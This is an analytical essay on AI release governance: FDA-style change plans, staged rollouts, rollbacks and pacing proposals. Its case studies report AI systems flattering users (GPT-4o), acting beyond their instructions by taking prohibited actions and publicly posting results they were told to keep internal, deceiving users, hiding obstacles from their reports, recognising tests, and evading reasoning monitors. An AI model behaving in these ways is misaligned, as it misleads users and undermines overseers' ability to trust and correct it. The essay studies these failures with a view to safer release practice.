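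Even a stable framework may commit a company to little. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often left important decisions to the company. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and some companies may test more often than they promise.

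### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with AI in medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI devices it had allowed typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input and don't change with use. Locking made the evidence easy to interpret, but it meant a manufacturer might need a new review each time it retrained its software on better data.

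The paper proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in advance. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. A manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes it describes without applying again, provided it follows the agreed method. The FDA's final guidance for AI software, from December 2024, says that the plan should have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
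- a protocol for making and testing them, which covers the data, retraining, performance tests with pass marks set in advance, and how updates will reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the changes might affect one another

If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan. A change outside the plan is subject to the normal rules, so an update cannot turn a tool approved for reading chest X-rays into one for diagnosing skin cancer.

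An early example was Caption Guidance, software that tells a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. According to the agency's later action plan on AI, the manufacturer had used a change plan to cover future modifications. In one trial, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle for 237 of them. A manufacturer can repeat that kind of measurement after retraining the software and compare the result with a pass mark.

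### Whether change plans suit general-purpose models

The FDA's method sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result, an advantage that AI developers could copy at once. A team that sees a disappointing refusal rate three days before launch will be tempted to decide that the drop is too small to matter, and a limit agreed two months earlier makes that harder.

The method works for Caption Guidance because the device has one purpose and experts can agree on what a good image looks like. A general-purpose model has no defined list of uses. Even if a plan set pass marks for programming, medical advice and refusals, fine-tuning could still damage something nobody had listed. Unlike most medical devices, a general-purpose model also has users who try to make it fail. The FDA also examines a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it. The EU code and SB 53 have developers write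 their own frameworks and submit or publish them, but neither requires a regulator to approve individual change plans.

Some parts of an AI system resemble a medical device, though. A classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons performs one task, and its developer can measure what share of dangerous requests it misses and what share of harmless ones it blocks. A plan could allow the developer to retrain it every day, as long as both rates stayed within agreed limits. A plan could also cover changes to serving software, because the new software is supposed to produce the same results as the old. For changes to the model's weights, a plan could speed up some testing but could not safely replace a broad search for new faults.

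### An illustrative rule

The following example rule combines these approaches. It is not any company's policy, and the numbers would need adjusting for a real product. It assumes that the developer has 10,000 dangerous requests for automated tests and that an outside tester has another 2,000 that the developer never sees.

| Change | Tests before release | When to repeat the full assessment |
|---|---|---|
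| New weights | All automated safety tests, all known jailbreaks, the private requests, and a week of outside testing on the exact version | Always |
| New safeguard that can only block answers | Stored attacks and harmless conversations, to count missed attacks and unnecessary blocks | If it replaces or loosens an existing safeguard and more attacks get through |
| New system prompt | All automated safety tests on the complete product, including its tools and long, hostile conversations | If the new version gives at least 40 more dangerous answers, or the prompt gives the model new permissions |
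| Change in serving | The same prompts on old and new servers, on every type of chip and under normal load, to compare word probabilities and refusals | If the differences exceed those between two unchanged servers and engineers cannot remove them |

The developer always compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. The limit of 40 comes from the earlier example, where the fully assessed version answered 2% of the requests. For the most serious harms, the developer might treat even one confirmed new failure as a reason to stop.

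The rule classifies a change by what it affects rather than by which file an engineer edited. xAI's July update would count as a new system prompt because it changed the instructions that reached the model, and it would have needed the tests with hostile conversations. The serving test has to run under normal load because some faults, like one of Anthropic's in 2025, depend on load.

Under this rule, Anthropic could release its improved classifier for Fable 5 within hours. It would also have to confirm that the older model that answers flagged requests had passed its own tests.

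In an emergency, a developer could add a blocking safeguard or return to an earlier tested version before running the remaining tests. It could not do this with new weights, even if it described them as a safety fix. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date should decide which row a change belongs in. A team that fine-tuned its model four days before launch would have to delay by at least three days or release the version it had already tested.

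## Widening access in stages and withdrawing a model

No set of tests finds every fault before release, so a developer can also limit how many people encounter the faults that remain. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few users first and to more as evidence comes in. Software projects do something similar with beta versions, but anyone who wants to try a Python beta can download it, whereas AI developers usually choose their early users. They can also cut those users off at any time if the model stays on their servers.

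A full sequence has four stages, although developers often shorten or skip one.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Faults in long, real tasks, mostly programming and research | Uses that have nothing to do with the staff's work |
| Selected outsiders | Dangerous abilities and faults in professional work | Private uses, such as asking for advice about a marriage |
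| A small share of ordinary users | Common faults in everyday use | Rare faults, and faults that users enjoy |
| Everyone | Rare faults and unforeseen uses | Whatever nobody recognises or reports |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes precautions that change as access to a model widens. The company keeps models in sandboxes (isolated test environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff use them, and adds protection against large-scale misuse when outsiders get access.

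### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI used the term "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In May it also published sample text from all four versions so that researchers could train people and classifiers to recognise machine-written text.

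OpenAI was publishing the model's weights, which it could never take back, so it released progressively larger versions, each to everyone at once. This gave other people time to prepare, but a small model is weak evidence about a larger one, which may be able to do things the small one can't.

Companies that keep the weights on their own servers can widen access to the full model in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI told the government who the partners were. OpenAI planned to open the models to everyone within weeks.

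GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited it to businesses at first so that they could deal with security weaknesses before the public had the model. The Next Web (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. A few days is long enough to notice an obvious fault in the model but gives a large company very little time to repair its own software.

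Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, giving it only to selected organisations through a programme called Glasswing because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Restrictions like this need not lead to general release. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users, so the products an ordinary business can buy are deliberately a step behind.

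### How much a small first group helps

Suppose a new model has a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, and the product gets 100 million uses a day. One affected person in 20 reports it, and the developer sees the pattern after ten reports. On average, the fault occurs 200 times before the developer discovers it, however many users have the model. Withdrawing the model then takes a day.

| Share of use on the new model | Cases a day | Days until discovery | Cases during withdrawal | Total cases |
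|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 10 | 210 |
| 10% | 100 | 2 | 100 | 300 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Starting with 1% of users prevents nearly 1,000 cases, but only if the developer waits 20 days before widening access. After a week, there would have been about 70 cases and three or four reports, and the developer would probably have gone ahead with the wider release. If it started with 10% of users, it would discover the fault in two days, but there would be 90 more cases than at 1%.

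A small first stage works best for catching faults so obvious or serious that a single case alerts the developer. If five cases were enough to reveal a fault, the developer would find it within a day of releasing the model to 1% of users. For faults that are hard to recognise, making them easier to report or having automated graders check a sample of conversations helps more than extending the stage by another week.

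### Whether small steps need stages

Some people who study AI companies doubt that staging matters much. They argue that few releases advance the frontier by a large amount, so releasing a model in stages usually gains little. They think staging would add almost nothing if a developer had already measured the model's dangerous abilities properly, left a safety margin and monitored for misuse, though they accept that no company does all of this well. They also expect staging to matter more once a modest gain in ability could make a catastrophe possible, and suggest that developers at first withhold fine-tuning and powerful tools from outsiders.

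That argument is reasonable for misuse, though it was easier to make before OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. It is weaker for misbehaviour by the model itself, because a model can behave much worse without gaining new abilities. OpenAI considered its April 2025 update to GPT-4o too minor to announce in advance, but had to withdraw it within days.

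An early stage also has to actually limit access. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelled "experimental", and within days anyone could use it free in the Gemini app. Google did not publish a safety report until the middle of April. A Google product director said that experimental releases were limited releases meant to gather feedback before the full launch. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a pledge made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing. Google said it had kept its commitments.

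The critics had the better case. The label warned users to expect flaws, but it didn't reduce the number of people exposed to the model, so it didn't justify publishing the safety results later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, had been there since May 2024, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the next update. Sycophancy is the habit of pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or the user's own good.

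For each update, OpenAI tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them in one model and evaluated that model. The April changes were meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to training can interact like this because they all alter the same weights.

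The automated tests of the combined model generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour and ratings with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, who talk with each new model, said it felt slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

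Despite a vague unease about the update, OpenAI went ahead because the numbers were good, starting the release on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday. The updated model flattered people, and also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

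The full rollback took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The company could do it that quickly because it still had a version that millions of people had used without this problem. The rollback didn't undo anything users had done over the weekend on the model's advice.

### Where a freeze would have helped

OpenAI's account mentions no change to the model between its evaluation and its release, so the tests applied to the version that shipped, which is one of the two things a freeze is meant to ensure. A ban on late changes would have left the model's fault in place.

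| Step | What a freeze or a related rule would have done |
|---|---|
| Combining the changes | A limit on how many could go in together would have lowered the risk and made the cause easier to trace |
| Automated tests | Nothing, because none of them measured sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Two more weeks would have given the testers time to work out what felt wrong |
| A/B test | A longer trial would probably have collected more approval |
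| Decision to release | A freeze would not have changed the decision, but a right for testers to hold the release might have |
| Rollout | A slower one would have exposed fewer people before Sunday |

The strongest argument for a freeze here is that it gives expert testers more time, but this helps only if somebody uses the time. OpenAI's testers had only an impression to report, and the company had no way to mark that as a reason to hold the release, as Python's release-blocker label does for bugs.

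The A/B test shows that a staged release can give misleading results, even though it tries the model on a small number of real users first. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged the trial partly by them, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. Extending the trial from thousands of people to millions would have made the result more precise, but it would have been just as misleading.

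### What a test for flattery would have done

OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of its pre-release checks.

A simple test for sycophancy would give the model poor business plans and decisions likely to hurt the user, and count how often it praises them. Suppose the old version praises 100 of 1,000 and the new one praises 160. If the two versions behaved alike, the difference between two runs would typically be about 15, so an increase of 60 would be very hard to explain by chance. The test should include good plans too, or a model that criticised everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI found that the memory feature sometimes made sycophancy worse, so some tests should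 use it.

A sycophancy score alone might not have stopped the release. OpenAI had tests for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. If OpenAI had treated a sycophancy score like the deception scores, it would have weighed a bad result against users' satisfaction with the model. The test needed a limit agreed in advance, as in the FDA's change plans.

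OpenAI's remedies followed the same reasoning. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a launch. It promised to block a launch on testers' judgement alone if necessary, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned an "alpha" stage in which users could volunteer to try a model early and comment on it. These volunteers may be more critical than users assigned to a trial without being asked, but they are also less typical.

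### A model paused during internal use

OpenAI stopped another model while only its own staff were using it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, describes a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

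Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit an obstacle. This one kept trying, and sometimes took actions that its instructions or restrictions prohibited. The existing tests had not shown this because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods. Many of OpenAI's controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to a result nobody would have approved.

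OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, after finding that models got worse at this as a task went on.
- It built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session until the user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

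The company then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored access for a limited group and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

This evidence is encouraging but modest. A model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, and there were few replays. One case OpenAI graded as low severity was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out first, and another assessor might have graded the case higher.

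Watching a few people use the model for real work exposed these faults, and a freeze would not have exposed them any sooner. The pause caused little disruption because no customers depended on the model, and the company could retrain it freely because it was nowhere near being a release candidate. But the company checked the repair against the failures that had prompted it, and passing such tests does not show that the fault is gone. Dubiński and colleagues produced models that passed tests of this kind and still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the models' original training.

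### GPT-6.1 Astra and the model that replaced it

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra much closer to its launch, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and the other of whether it honestly reported what it had done.

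Some outlets called this a cancellation, while Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* called it a delay. Both are partly right, because OpenAI abandoned that version but said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, as Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. In software terms, OpenAI rejected the release candidate and kept the branch. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, whereas Python 3.15 was eight days late.

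Between the two dates, OpenAI added a test to its published list of tests for deception towards users. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September, lists two such tests, one on programming tasks and one with a broken search tool. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from 7 October, also lists a test called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI used the same heading for GPT-6.2. The name suggests a test of whether a model hides the fact that something blocked its work, which is close to the second fault in GPT-6.1.

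OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 were mixed. Mowshowitz lists the highlights from its system card:

- On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.
- Both were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work.
- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests.
- In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

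OpenAI apparently brought GPT-6.2 back to roughly its predecessor's standard, but not in everything. One of the remaining weaknesses resembles a reason for withholding GPT-6.1. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld model, so they don't show how much the extra weeks of work achieved. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the scores overstate GPT-6.2's good behaviour.

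The repair also caused, or at least coincided with, other problems, including the weak refusals that SecureBio found. A newly trained replacement for a failed candidate needs its own search for faults.

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 but should not have been the one to make it, given the commercial pressure it faced. OpenAI abandoned the launch the day before its annual developer conference, and some customers said they would switch to Anthropic. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, which top management can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. Everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board. The withheld model shows that this process can stop a launch even when the company could lose business, but one case is weak evidence of what would happen if more money were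 at stake.

### Harm that a withdrawal cannot undo

A model with tools can do harm while only its developer has it, though developers mostly think of release as the moment when harm becomes possible. OpenAI's long-running model did such harm on a small scale. Staff had told it to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it also submitted them to a public website where programmers were competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries credit it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing.

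The leaked method was harmless and even useful. If the model had published a password or a customer's data, closing the submission would have been just as ineffective. Jackson also reports that OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, and that the company apparently took weeks to tell officials.

The break-in at Hugging Face also happened during testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI cited that incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability as evidence of growing risk, and promised stronger monitoring and more secure research environments. The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for models at the highest level of risk, regardless of release plans. A feature freeze begins too late to prevent this kind of harm, so developers need a check before they first give the model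 tools and real work inside the company.

Published weights are the other case that withdrawal can't fix, because anyone can keep a copy, run it without a monitor and fine-tune away its refusals. Taking the file down stops further downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies. A developer can reduce the risk by serving the finished model from its own machines for a few months, while it can still switch the model off, and then publishing the weights. This is a better test than GPT-2's staged release, which began with smaller models, because people try the same weights they will later be able to download, though it doesn't show what they will do once they can retrain the model.

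Even for a model on the developer's own servers, a rollback works only if there is a suitable version to return to. The old version may no longer work well for customers who have rebuilt their products around the new one. It may also be open to a jailbreak that the new one resists, in which case the developer has to choose between that weakness and the fault that prompted the rollback. It is safest to keep the previous version running, with its own prompt and classifiers up to date, until the new one has been in general use for some time.

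### The cost of waiting

Every extra stage delays a model's benefits, including some improvements in safety. The developer also loses sales. If users switch to a rival that tested its model less, the delay may do little to reduce total harm.

Investors may punish delay less than companies fear, though the evidence is slight. Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November 2026, when the company announced that it was slowing part of its own work. That rise was measured on a single morning and could have had many causes.

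The announcement accompanied an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. Three would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Another concerns the overall pace of frontier development.

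The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A developer whose frontier model is significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

The wait would work like a freeze on one use of the model, though the public might have access all along. It would give people time to find faults before the model helps build the next one. If they discover in the second month that the model deceives its users, it will not yet have helped to write its successor's code or training data. Given the experiments with number sequences, the wait is a reasonable precaution.

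Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model (the initial training on a huge body of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh repeats Reuters' point that 14 days is far shorter than the period Amodei wants in law.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much each of these waits would delay two milestones. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and used its computer model for the estimates.

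| Wait before a new model helps with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. But the proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many modest improvements. The word "materially" causes the same difficulty in the EU code of practice.

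Anthropic's pretraining delay does much less in this model. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A delay protects more when it interrupts the process producing the risk.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is much too short. He and his colleagues expect that learning to align superintelligent AI will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want an immediate pause in AI research and development, and then an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes careful companies can make the risks very small. The two sides disagree mainly about how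 long the safety problem will take to solve. A rule that gains a few months is a serious contribution if the problem takes a year or two, but mostly useful as practice if it takes ten.

Other critics doubt Anthropic's strategy itself. Amodei argues that a leading company can move its rivals towards safer habits, for instance because job candidates tell other firms which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while setting a safety standard that is still badly inadequate. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. The voluntary delays since then are some evidence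 against that view, but they are short.

A legally required wait would apply to every company within the law's reach, so careful companies would lose less by waiting than they would under a voluntary one. Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, or even its internal use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk. The government would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees with giving the government this power but expects its judgements to be disputed, because nobody can yet measure such risks well. An agency would find it hard to justify a ban if testers only felt that a model was slightly off, as they did with GPT-4o, so stopping the release would still depend on the company.
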